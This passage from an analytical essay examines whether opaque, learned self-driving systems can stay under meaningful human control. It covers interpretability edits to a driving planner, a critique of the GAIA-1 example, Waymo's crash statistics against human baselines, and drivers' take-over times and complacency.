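Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a military version of this contrast. An opaque threat-detection system flags an unarmed person. If the system only advises, a guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same software runs in an autonomous weapon, the mistake can lead to an attack, perhaps too far away for anyone to call it off. Opacity also makes it harder to prevent the mistake by restricting where the weapon operates, since its users may not know what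 could trigger it.

The contrast is sound, but it has more to do with supervision than with opacity. A fully transparent weapon with the same fault would attack the same person if nobody was monitoring it. When a car acts alone, transparency helps only if people use it before the trip to find faults and set limits, or afterwards to establish what went wrong.

The line between advice and action is also less clear than Gros and colleagues suggest. Lane-keeping assistance steers the car rather than advising the driver, who has to notice its mistakes and override them. Current Level 2 cars work this way for entire city trips. Whether the exemption for supervised systems is justified therefore depends on how well people supervise them.

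### Explaining, predicting and changing

Gros and colleagues write as if opacity damaged people's ability to debug, interpret and control a system all at once. Their argument combines three different claims: that people cannot explain a decision, cannot predict it and cannot change it. Each claim would mean something different in the case of, for example, an automated car that tends to pass cyclists too closely on wet roads and one day knocks somebody down.

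| Claim | In this case | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot explain the decision | Nobody can tell the cyclist why the car came so close | Victims and courts lack an account that they are owed, and the company learns slowly | Engineers may know when it happens and be able to stop it |
| People cannot predict the decision | Nobody knew that wet roads had this effect | Nobody understood the effects of using the car, so tracing fails and a responsibility gap may open | Engineers may be able to correct the fault once they find it |
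| People cannot change the decision | Engineers know about the close passes, but nothing they try prevents them | People have lost control of this behaviour and can only withdraw the car | Whoever knowingly keeps the car on the road can still be to blame |

None of these claims implies the others. Engineers who have tested the car on a thousand wet roads can predict the close passes without being able to explain them. They can also prevent the passes by keeping the car off the road in rain, still without being able to explain them. Or they might discover that reflections from the wet surface interfere with the cameras, which would fully explain the passes, but have no remedy until a better camera is available.

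Opacity directly supports only the claim about explanation. Wood and Rebera distinguish two sources of opacity. The first is that a network can be too large for anyone to examine, or its makers may replace it before anyone could finish a review. The second is that, even with unlimited time, people may be unable to tell which parts of the program come from human instructions and which from patterns in the data. More staff and better tools would help with the size of the network, but less obviously with the second source.

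Calvert, Johnsen and George, in *Automated Vehicles*, connect this to the claim about prediction. They write that when people cannot follow how a self-learning system decides, the car may do something in exceptional circumstances that nobody foresaw. Marino and Tamburrini, in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, similarly doubt that the makers of a learning robot can guarantee how it behaves even under normal conditions, though buyers would like the user manual to do so.

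The claim about prediction is the best-supported part of the case, and it is enough to cast doubt on whether the tracing condition is met. But a long test record allows confident forecasts for familiar conditions and much weaker forecasts for unfamiliar ones, so the claim supports restricting where a car may drive at least as much as it supports rejecting the technology.

The claim about change would undermine control the most if true, but it has the least support. Calvert and colleagues list several ways to alter a car's behaviour without interpreting its model. If the sensors work badly in low light, the approved conditions can exclude twilight. An update can lower the top speed or increase the distance the car keeps from other vehicles. These measures are crude, and a daylight restriction does not fix the fault in the network, but they do change how the car behaves on the road. Gros and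 colleagues mention Tesla's recalls only as a cause of public distrust, although a recall can also correct cars already sold.

### Changing a network from the inside

Engineers can sometimes intervene in the network itself. Motzkus and Bernhard studied GTRS, a research planner that rates a large set of possible paths and picks the best. They inserted a sparse autoencoder just before the rating stage. This second network re-expresses the planner's internal numbers as a list of features, only some of which can be active at once. The hope is that each feature will correspond to something people recognise. To interpret a feature, they looked at the scenes that activated it most. Several features responded to a car ahead, and one to yellow road markings at left turns.

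They then measured how strongly each feature influenced the planner's ratings and set three of them permanently to zero. One had a negative influence on several ratings, and the other two were closely correlated with it. They did not retrain the planner or remove any training data. Its overall score on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, rose to 0.593, from 0.524 for the original planner and 0.496 for the planner with the autoencoder but no features set to zero.

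With the three features off, the planner's score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, and its score for staying within the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875. Its score for progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The planner had become more cautious, so the researchers had shifted its balance between safety and progress, which is close to what Gros and colleagues say people cannot do.

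The experiment shows that engineers can change a network's decisions without retraining it, but not that they can make any correction they want. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their effect on the ratings and switched them off in every scene, which is far cruder than teaching a car to leave cyclists more room in the rain. They also ran the test on a benchmark, not on the road. They say that fully understanding such features is still a largely open research problem.

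GTRS also complicates the second premise. It gives each path separate ratings for collisions, traffic lights, staying on the road and progress, so its priorities are partly legible, but it isn't clear what each rating depends on. Motzkus and Bernhard found that a feature for a car close ahead influenced the traffic-light rating, presumably because cars tend to bunch up at lights. A planner's rating for obeying traffic lights can thus depend partly on something other than the lights.

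Several authors agree that deep-learning systems are opaque but do not conclude that control is lost. Umbrello and Yampolskiy, writing in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, regard opaque decision structures in automated vehicles as a risk and propose a design method that builds in the values of the people affected to keep meaningful human control. *CARE-Drive* agrees that end-to-end models offer no intermediate steps for people to compare with human reasons, but treats this as a reason to test the models from outside. Wood and Rebera believe that people of good character and trained judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about how the systems function. Their argument is more convincing for a commander who decides when to deploy a weapon than for a passenger who has bought a ride.

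### The case of GAIA-1

Gros and colleagues base their case study on "Gaia", which they describe as the British company Wayve's autonomous driving technology. They say it learns to drive directly from raw sensor data and represents the state of the art in cars that rely solely on deep learning. They take their technical details from Wayve's paper on GAIA-1, but that paper describes a different kind of system.

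Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA-1*, present a model that generates driving video. It can take in a stretch of video, a text description and two numbers for each moment, the car's speed and the curvature of its path. The software represents each image as 576 "tokens", drawn from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192, and the model predicts the next token from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts text. A separate network turns the predicted tokens back into video. In simplified notation, training minimises

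L = − Σ log p(next image token | earlier image tokens, text, speed and curvature)

The sum covers all the tokens in the training videos, and it is small when the model gives a high probability to what the camera recorded next. Speed and curvature appear only as inputs, to the right of the bar. The model outputs images and no steering commands, so it cannot drive a car. The 2023 version also ran slower than real time.

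Wayve has consistently presented the GAIA models as tools for developing a driver. In its press release, Wayve (2023) recommended GAIA-1 for researching, training and validating driving systems. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the company uses GAIA-2 to stress-test its driving models, and James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports a similar purpose for GAIA-3. The mistake is understandable because the GAIA-1 paper has "for autonomous driving" in its title and expresses the hope that driving models will one day incorporate world models.

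The mistake doesn't refute the general argument. Wayve's actual driving software is also a learned end-to-end model, and Gros and colleagues could have used it to make their point about implicit priorities. But they lose their only worked example, and so have no evidence from a system that makes driving decisions. They worry that such a system may quietly put convenience before safety. GAIA-1 has nine billion parameters and was trained on 4,700 hours of London driving, but it never has to choose between convenience and safety. The GAIA-1 paper therefore provides no evidence either way about how a Wayve car treats a cyclist.

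The corrected example slightly supports the opposing view. Engineers can use a video generator to stage situations and watch how a separate driving model responds. This helps them predict the model's behavior without having to explain it. Hu and colleagues made the simulated car veer out of its lane, which the expert drivers in the training data had not done, and the generated video showed an oncoming vehicle swerving to avoid it. Waymo (2026) describes its world model as a way to explore situations that its fleet has never observed.

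Such tests are only as good as the generated scenes. Hu and colleagues support their claims about unfamiliar situations with selected examples, and a swerve that looks realistic may not be what a real driver would do. The generator is also an opaque network, so engineers who rely on it use one model they cannot interpret to examine another. The survey *World Models* (2026) still lists as an open question how much photorealistic generation improves a car's planning, rather than just supplying extra data.

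The case also shows that the word "explicit" is ambiguous. Gros and colleagues call GAIA-1's world model implicit because nobody wrote down its objects and relations. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) classes the same model as explicit because it generates future scenes step by step. Both descriptions are correct, since people can see the scenes GAIA-1 predicts but cannot tell from the model why it predicts them.

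### New places and new situations

Gros and colleagues also argue that deep learning adapts poorly. They say that trained systems fail when a scene differs slightly from the training data, and that unexpected road closures or new layouts can also cause failures. They add that these systems cannot transfer knowledge from one situation to the next without an explicit world model. If this were right, a car's test record would be a poor guide to how it would handle new situations. They support their argument with general critiques of deep learning, not with tests of driving models.

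Results from newer driving models are hard to reconcile with the view that learned models cannot carry anything over to a new place. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* recounts that an early Wayve model could drive around the block in Cambridge after less than 40 hours of recorded driving, and that the company now has a single AI for different vehicles and countries. In an undated presentation that looks ahead to production cars from 2026, Wayve reports hands-off driving in 90 major cities within three months, including Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan, which were not in the training data. Wayve calls this "strong zero-shot adaptability", which is a sales claim and doesn't show how often a person had to step in.

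However, driving in a new city is an easier test than handling a new kind of event. Most of what happens in Varese also happens in London, but safety depends on rare events that may be missing from anyone's recordings. Waymo concedes that a simulator trained only on a company's own road data learns from limited experience, so it builds its world model on Genie 3, which was pre-trained on a vast and varied set of videos. Waymo is thus responding to the limits of learning by using more sources, and success in simulation will not show whether this is enough on the road.

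The work of Motzkus and Bernhard provides better evidence for the sceptics' view than the sceptics' own paper does. A planner that judges traffic lights partly by the car in front may make a mistake when that car has stopped for some other reason. In a second planner, iPAD, the researchers found that removing the rear camera did not change the internal features. The planner had evidently learned not to rely on that camera, and people may not notice this until danger approaches from behind.

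Gros and colleagues are right that a network of this kind does not revise its world model when it meets a closed road. They count this as a defect, but it also means the car drives with the model engineers tested. Wood and Rebera class programs that rewrite themselves while running as systems nobody can understand, even in principle. An explicit world model would make such revisions readable, but somebody would still have to read them before the car acted on them.

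## The view that safe results matter more than human control

Gros and colleagues disagree with the Delft researchers about what control requires, but both assume that an automated car should be under human control. A third position is that if a driverless car injures far fewer people than human drivers do, it hardly matters who controls it or whether anyone can interpret its network. The arguments for this position come from philosophers who find the phrase "meaningful human control" vague or the demand for explanations misplaced, and from road-safety researchers and officials who want to judge cars by their crash records. Some of these philosophers would reject the position themselves.

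### What the phrase means and what the control is for

The philosopher Scott Robbins examines each word of "meaningful human control" separately. "Meaningful" may describe the person, which rules out a child or a drunk adult at the wheel, or the control, which rules out a driver who cannot react in time. It may also refer to whatever is meaningful in life, such as judgements of good and bad, which people might want to keep for themselves. "Human" can refer to the designer, the operator, the government or the person affected by the system. Robbins gives the example of himself cycling through a city. He tries to catch a driver's eye before he decides what to do, but he cannot do this with a driverless car. "Control" may be control over the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the places where people use the system.

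A company can have control in one of these senses and lack it in another. Its engineers may choose every recording in the training set, while the cyclist beside the car cannot tell whether it has detected her. If a law required meaningful human control without defining it, the company would not know whether it had complied. Robbins still regards the concept as critical and wants designers to work out which people need which kind of control. The vagueness he describes is a reason to write the requirement more precisely rather than drop it.

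Jovana Davidovic, also a philosopher, distinguishes five purposes that human control might serve: safety, responsibility, the dignity of the people affected, democratic consent, and the stability of institutions, for which the mere appearance of control may be enough. Each purpose calls for a different arrangement. If the aim is safety, evidence about what works should determine where to put a person, if anywhere. If the aim is legal responsibility, strict liability can make an owner answerable without giving the owner any influence over the car. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025), a later comment on weapons, Davidovic calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exert control, because she thinks workable policies depend on one.

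Davidovic's question provides the best argument for the results-first view. Control is a means, so if a long record of safe driving protects people better than a supervisor or a readable network would, and the law names somebody to answer for the remaining crashes, then society already has the two things it mainly wanted from control. This argument works for safety and legal liability, but it doesn't address the other purposes on her list. For example, a low crash rate does not show that anyone consented to how the cars behave. Her last purpose could even be served by deliberately nominal control, in which a human backup makes no statistical difference to safety but reassures pedestrians.

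### Explaining decisions instead of deciders

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) criticises the demand that people be able to explain what AI does. He reads it as an attempt to secure control, since someone who knows why an algorithm reached a decision can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. His main objection is that the demand should apply to particular decisions rather than to whoever or whatever makes them. We expect people to explain a decision that could do serious harm, such as the refusal of a loan, but not every decision they make. By the same reasoning, nobody needs to know why a car kept slightly further from the kerb than usual.

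The "catch" in Robbins's title is a separate argument. An explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But if they know that, he argues, they can write those considerations into ordinary software and don't need machine learning.

This argument is unconvincing for driving. People know that a pedestrian stepping off the kerb is a good reason to brake and a shadow is not, but they cannot write a rule that tells the two apart in a camera image. When Motional's engineers discovered that their planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist, they could see at once that this was a bad reason. The explanation helped them even though they still needed the learned planner.

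Robbins's main objection is stronger, but it does not support the results-first view. He concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. A bank can follow that rule by not letting its networks refuse loans, but a carmaker cannot separate its decisions this way, because the network that keeps the car in its lane may also produce a swerve that kills a passenger, and nobody knows beforehand which manoeuvre will need explaining. Strictly applied, the rule would keep learned models from driving at all, which is further than Gros and colleagues go.

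*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* supports judging by results more directly. It argues that what people hope to get from explanations is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends pursuing the same benefits by judging automated decisions by their outcomes. This proposal suits driving better than lending because people usually notice a collision, whereas a rejected loan applicant, as Robbins points out, may never find out that the bank was wrong.

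### Licensing a driver whom nobody can read

Human drivers are opaque too. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour and never learns how the candidate's brain distinguishes a cyclist from a lamp post. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) makes the equivalent point about scientists who classify data by hand. Irrelevant features can unconsciously influence them, and they cannot accurately report everything that went on in their heads, but their colleagues can still have good grounds to trust them. Opacity alone should not disqualify a car from driving if it does not disqualify a person.

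That answers the blanket objection to opacity, but it does not justify testing automated cars as briefly as human drivers. The examiner can keep the test short because she already knows a lot about people in general. She can assume that someone who gives way to a cyclist in a black jacket will also recognise one in a yellow raincoat. Nobody can assume this of a network, as the classifier that mistook snow for wolves showed, so a network needs a much longer and more varied test.

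*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes such a test, the "Driving Intelligence Test", which estimates a car's crash rate by placing it in simulated traffic where other road users make human errors with set probabilities. The designers adjust each probability, within bounds, to bring the mix of simulated crash types closer to real statistics. To simplify this, they assume that crashes rise in proportion to the errors behind them, so that twice as many red-light violations would cause twice as many red-light crashes. The test does not examine the car's internals. Its weakness is that the simulation concentrates on other people's mistakes. If the car has an unusual fault, such as failing to detect yellow raincoats, the test will reveal it only if the simulation includes them.

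### The crash record

The other way to test a driver is to count real crashes. The most useful recent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States. For most of the period it covers, companies had to report even light contact to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to police, disregarding the vehicle's expensive sensors and well-known operator. Of 736 crashes, 159 definitely or possibly met this standard.

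Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of those. They covered about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The human baseline was about 900,000 police-recorded crash involvements over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years. It excluded interstates and freeways because the driverless cars did not use them. In the table, a ratio below 1 favours Waymo, and the 95% confidence interval gives the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

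| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
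| Being rear-ended | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall result, 68% fewer crashes per mile, is solid, but some of the details are not. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that figure just includes no difference from human drivers. Waymo's three cyclist crashes are compatible with anything from a rate 62% below the human one to a rate almost four times as high. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate 50 million miles would have produced only about 1.1. An average human driver would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of having none over the same distance.

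Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but changing a few borderline decisions would not change their conclusion. They counted 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, and would have had to count about 203 for Waymo's rate to match the human rate.

More worryingly, the companies write the descriptions and may make their own cars look blameless. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify such descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the contact data for his main estimate. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with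 1 for human drivers. His data cover all operators but do not measure crashes per mile.

In more recent figures, Waymo reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injuries or deaths. The larger sample also eases the worry about cyclists. Over 220.6 million miles to March 2026, Waymo counted nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 56 expected from its human baseline. Waymo is assessing its own safety here, but it publishes the report numbers so that others can check.

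### Disputes about the baseline

How much safer Waymo's cars are depends heavily on the comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues don't adjust for unreported crashes, and they use the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's method gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes in the city. Teoh and colleagues' figures give 76%, and only 35% for crashes of all kinds, although Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that counting miles solves one problem, but that the comparison is still only as valid as its match of places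 and driving conditions.

The match is imperfect in ways that probably make Waymo look safer than it is. Nearly half of Waymo's counted crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes tend to cause less serious injuries. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Many of the cars also drive with no one inside. When Jang looked only at crashes in which the driverless car was occupied, the gap between Waymo and human drivers in the share of crashes with injuries shrank by about 42%. Empty cars do mean that fewer people get hurt, but that isn't evidence of skilful driving.

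The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a description of how people actually drive, but add that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. One substitute is to compare its cars with drivers of the newest models, as Di Lillo and colleagues did using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that property-damage claims were 88% lower than for drivers overall and 86% lower than for drivers of the newest cars. Injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively. Comparing Waymo with newer cars therefore narrows the gap very little, but how it compares with careful drivers is still unknown.

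Almost all the evidence concerns one company, Waymo, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to license cars on results. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that met the institute's standard, but without mileage figures nobody can calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues want the regulator to require mileage reports by month and location. Waymo also runs a hybrid system, so although its record counts against the idea that learned driving software is bound to be dangerous, it does not show that a pure end-to-end model would do as well.

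### Faults that an average hides

Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state road-safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but accept human drivers' deadly record. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as preferring data from millions of miles of driving to reactions to "a single viral video". His complaint has some merit, since two notorious crashes, one by an Uber test car in 2018 and one by a Cruise car, were enough to damage public confidence and end both programmes, according to Teoh and colleagues.

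But a single incident reveals more about a fleet than about human drivers. One person's blind spot is mostly that person's problem, whereas a fault in shared software is present in every car that runs it. An average can easily conceal such a fault:

overall crash rate = Σ (share of miles in a situation × crash rate in that situation)

Suppose a fleet has 0.3 times the human crash rate on 99% of its miles, but ten times the human rate on the other 1%, which it drives near cyclists in heavy rain. If human drivers crash equally often in both conditions, the fleet's overall rate is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.4 times theirs. It would be 60% safer on average but still very dangerous to cyclists in heavy rain. Some faults may not show up in crash figures for a long time, such as the one that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses and led the company to recall its software.

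Regulators should ask for a separate crash rate for each situation. But rare situations produce few crashes, so the estimates are least certain where a hidden fault is most likely. Regulators can also break the rates down only by categories that someone thought to record.

### Who decides the trade-offs

Two versions of the software could injure the same number of people, with one protecting passengers better and the other protecting cyclists better. Somebody at the company would then have to choose which to release, because the totals are equal. Injury rates per mile can also leave out part of the harm. Teoh and colleagues point out that if robotaxis put more traffic on the roads, the extra miles could cancel the benefit of having fewer people exposed to injury.

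Supporters of licensing by results can reasonably answer that a public authority could set a maximum rate of harm for each group of road users and ban any fleet that exceeded it. But the authority's reasons would then govern what the cars do, which is what the Delft researchers mean by tracking distal reasons. Licensing by results would become a means of human control, as long as the authority rather than the company chose what to measure.

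### The next software release

A crash record measures the safety of the software that drove those miles. About 80% of the Waymo miles in the institute's comparison date from 2024. By the time the comparison appeared in July 2026, Waymo was fitting its sixth-generation system to a new vehicle and preparing to go driverless in four more cities. Since retraining can change a network's behaviour in any situation, the old record doesn't guarantee that the new software is safe, even on streets where the earlier version drove.

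Teoh and colleagues find some reassurance in Waymo's history. Earlier studies put its crash rate 64% and 55% below that of human drivers, so Waymo seems to have kept up its standard while the technology and the territory changed. This is fair evidence that Waymo prepares its releases carefully, and a reason to expect the next one to be good too. But Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in new places or for other companies.

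Testing each release on the road would take a long time and expose other road users to any fault in the meantime. A new version with no serious-injury crashes would need to drive about 13 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below Waymo's human baseline of 0.23 per million miles. The same test for fatal crashes, using the human rate in the institute's data, would require about 136 million miles. Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, with the whole fleet on the new version, the first test would take under a month and the second more than eight months.

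## Whether drivers and remote assistants can correct a decision in time

Any new release will make some mistakes that testing did not reveal. Drivers, who must constantly supervise partially automated cars, and remote assistants, who advise driverless ones, are expected to catch these mistakes on the road. Their control is meaningful only if they can recognise a mistake in time to change the outcome, and if stepping in usually improves it.

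### How long a driver takes

Suppose a supervised car approaches a delivery van stopped in its lane and does not slow down. The driver has to notice the problem, understand that the car won't brake, decide whether to brake or steer, and then move her hands or feet. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides a take-over into the same four phases.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard figures for how quickly drivers take over, based on 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from a take-over request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 mean times in these studies averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so drivers had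 no need to hurry.

Researchers sometimes time the first glance at the road or the return of the hands to the wheel, but they most often measure the total takeover time. Comparing conditions within a study still gives some idea of what takes up that time.

| Stage | What the driver has to do | Effects on the total time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | See, hear or feel that something is wrong | 1.41 s faster with an audible alert than with a visual one alone; 0.58 s faster with a request than without; 0.29 s slower during a hands-free visual task |
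| Understanding | Work out what is happening around the car | 0.49 s slower with other traffic around |
| Deciding | Choose to brake, steer or leave the car alone | No separate figure; drivers were 1.00 s faster the second time they took over, which probably reflects understanding and deciding together |
| Acting | Return hands and feet to the controls and use them | 1.33 s slower when holding a device |

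We can only approximately match each effect to a single stage because the stages overlap, and the figures for audible alerts and traffic come from five studies or fewer. People were much quicker when they had almost nothing to understand or decide. In one experiment, they braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. Movement can take up a large share of the total time. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which people took longer to move their arms back from another task than to perceive and process the alert.

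*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a newer review of 100 papers published since 2010, reports that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between traffic situations. This suggests that much of the variation in take-over time comes from the conscious part of the take-over. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who understood the situation better looked back at the road sooner, but that understanding added little to explaining when they consciously took over.

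The average take-over time is a poor guide to safety. Liang and colleagues point out that a minority of drivers need much longer than the mean. Zhang and colleagues add that some researchers left out participants who never reacted, which makes the averages too low. They also warn that a fast response can be dangerous, because drivers under time pressure sometimes brake or swerve too hard. However, only five of their 129 studies used a real car, and people may react faster when the danger is real. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs in four manufacturers' records.

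### How far the car travels meanwhile

If the car keeps its speed v during a take-over of t seconds and then brakes at a deceleration a, it stops after

d = v × t + v² / 2a

The table gives the first part of this distance, which the car covers before the driver does anything. All the times are averages from Zhang and colleagues.

| Driver's situation | Take-over time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
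|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for an obvious stop sign | 0.87 s | 12 m | 24 m |
| Supervising at Level 2 | 2.14 s | 30 m | 59 m |
| All studies | 2.72 s | 38 m | 76 m |
| Holding a device | 3.61 s | 50 m | 100 m |

Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared adds 12 metres at 50 km/h and 48 metres at 100 km/h. With the overall average, the car therefore needs about 50 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 124 metres from 100 km/h.

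These times start when an alert sounds or an event begins. A learned model that misjudges the van may give no alert, because it has not detected a problem. The driver then has to infer the mistake from the car's motion, which she can't do until the car fails to do something it normally does.

For example, a car that brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared from 50 km/h starts slowing about 32 metres from the van. Until then, a car that hasn't detected the van behaves like one that has. If the driver then takes 2.14 seconds to reach the brake, the Level 2 average, she touches it about two metres from the van. If she was poised to brake and takes 0.87 seconds, she stops with about eight metres to spare. She could brake before the car is due to, but doing so every time would mean driving it herself.

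Recordings from real roads show that drivers often take over without being asked. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of Level 2 take-overs by 364 drivers. They kept 6,206 after removing those in which the driver took over only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the take-overs that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, though, and it arises partly because pressing the brake often switches these systems off.

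In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Brakes take time to work and the conflict was already under way, so this doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse, but it does mean that a driver can take over without having corrected the mistake yet. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

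A manual review of 749 of the most critical take-overs found 323 in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those, the vehicle was clearly visible on the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded signals. A supervisor is there to catch such errors, and in these clips someone did. But because the collection contains only take-overs, it cannot show how often a driver should have intervened and did not.

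A Level 3 car should make the task easier by requesting a take-over in advance. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises experiments on how much warning people need. In one, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. In another, they were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds' notice, which at 100 km/h would require the car to detect a problem 440 to 830 metres ahead. A longer warning is not always better, according to Liang and colleagues, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the individual driver will need and add a buffer.

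Some cars on the road fall far short of these figures. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two real vehicles reached the limits of their steering systems. One requested a take-over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Drivers needed more time than that even to brake for an obvious stop sign.

### Why a better system gets a worse supervisor

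In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described why people struggle to supervise automated systems. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators' skills also deteriorate without practice, even though the situations left to them are the difficult ones.

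*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli et al., 2019) extended the argument to machine learning. People who work with a reliable system tend to become complacent, or to doubt their own judgement when it conflicts with the system's output. The paper concludes that, except in special circumstances, nobody should use such systems for safety-critical decisions unless they are significantly better than humans at the task. It suggests that the most promising remedy is to give the person and the machine complementary work, so that neither merely monitors the other.

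In a car, the decline in attention is partly reasonable, because each uneventful trip with a good system is sound evidence that the next will be uneventful too. A driver whose car has handled the same junction two hundred times has little reason to expect it to fail the next time. She may look away, as the safety operator of the Uber test car did before the fatal crash in 2018, or watch the road without following what is happening. Liang and colleagues name long passive monitoring as a cause of fatigue, which leaves a driver with less mental capacity to regain awareness of the situation.

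A simple calculation shows how much this can matter:

uncaught mistakes per km = mistakes per km × share the driver misses

Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and its driver catches 99% of them. One mistake then gets through every 100,000 km. The next version makes a mistake only every 10,000 km, but the driver has relaxed and now catches 90%. One mistake still gets through every 100,000 km, so the trip is no safer despite the tenfold improvement in the software. If the driver caught fewer than 90%, the trip would be more dangerous than it was with the older version.

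Those percentages are invented, and real ones can't be estimated from the take-over experiments. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, the same people drove under several conditions, and participants generally knew they were in a study of automated driving. They were one second faster on the second take-over, which shows how much recent practice helps. A person whose car fails once a year doesn't get that practice, so the published averages probably overstate how quickly people supervising the best Level 2 systems would take over.

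This also weakens the exemption that Gros and colleagues make for opaque systems under a driver's supervision. A driver can correct a slow mistake, such as waiting too long behind a parked van, and has a fair chance of correcting one that develops over several seconds. She has little chance of correcting a sudden mistake at speed unless she is already prepared for it, and the longer the car drives reliably, the less reason she has to stay prepared.

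### What remote assistants can do

Remote assistants do not have to watch constantly, because the car requests help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, replied that its specialists can give only information or advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver. The lorry follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do it.

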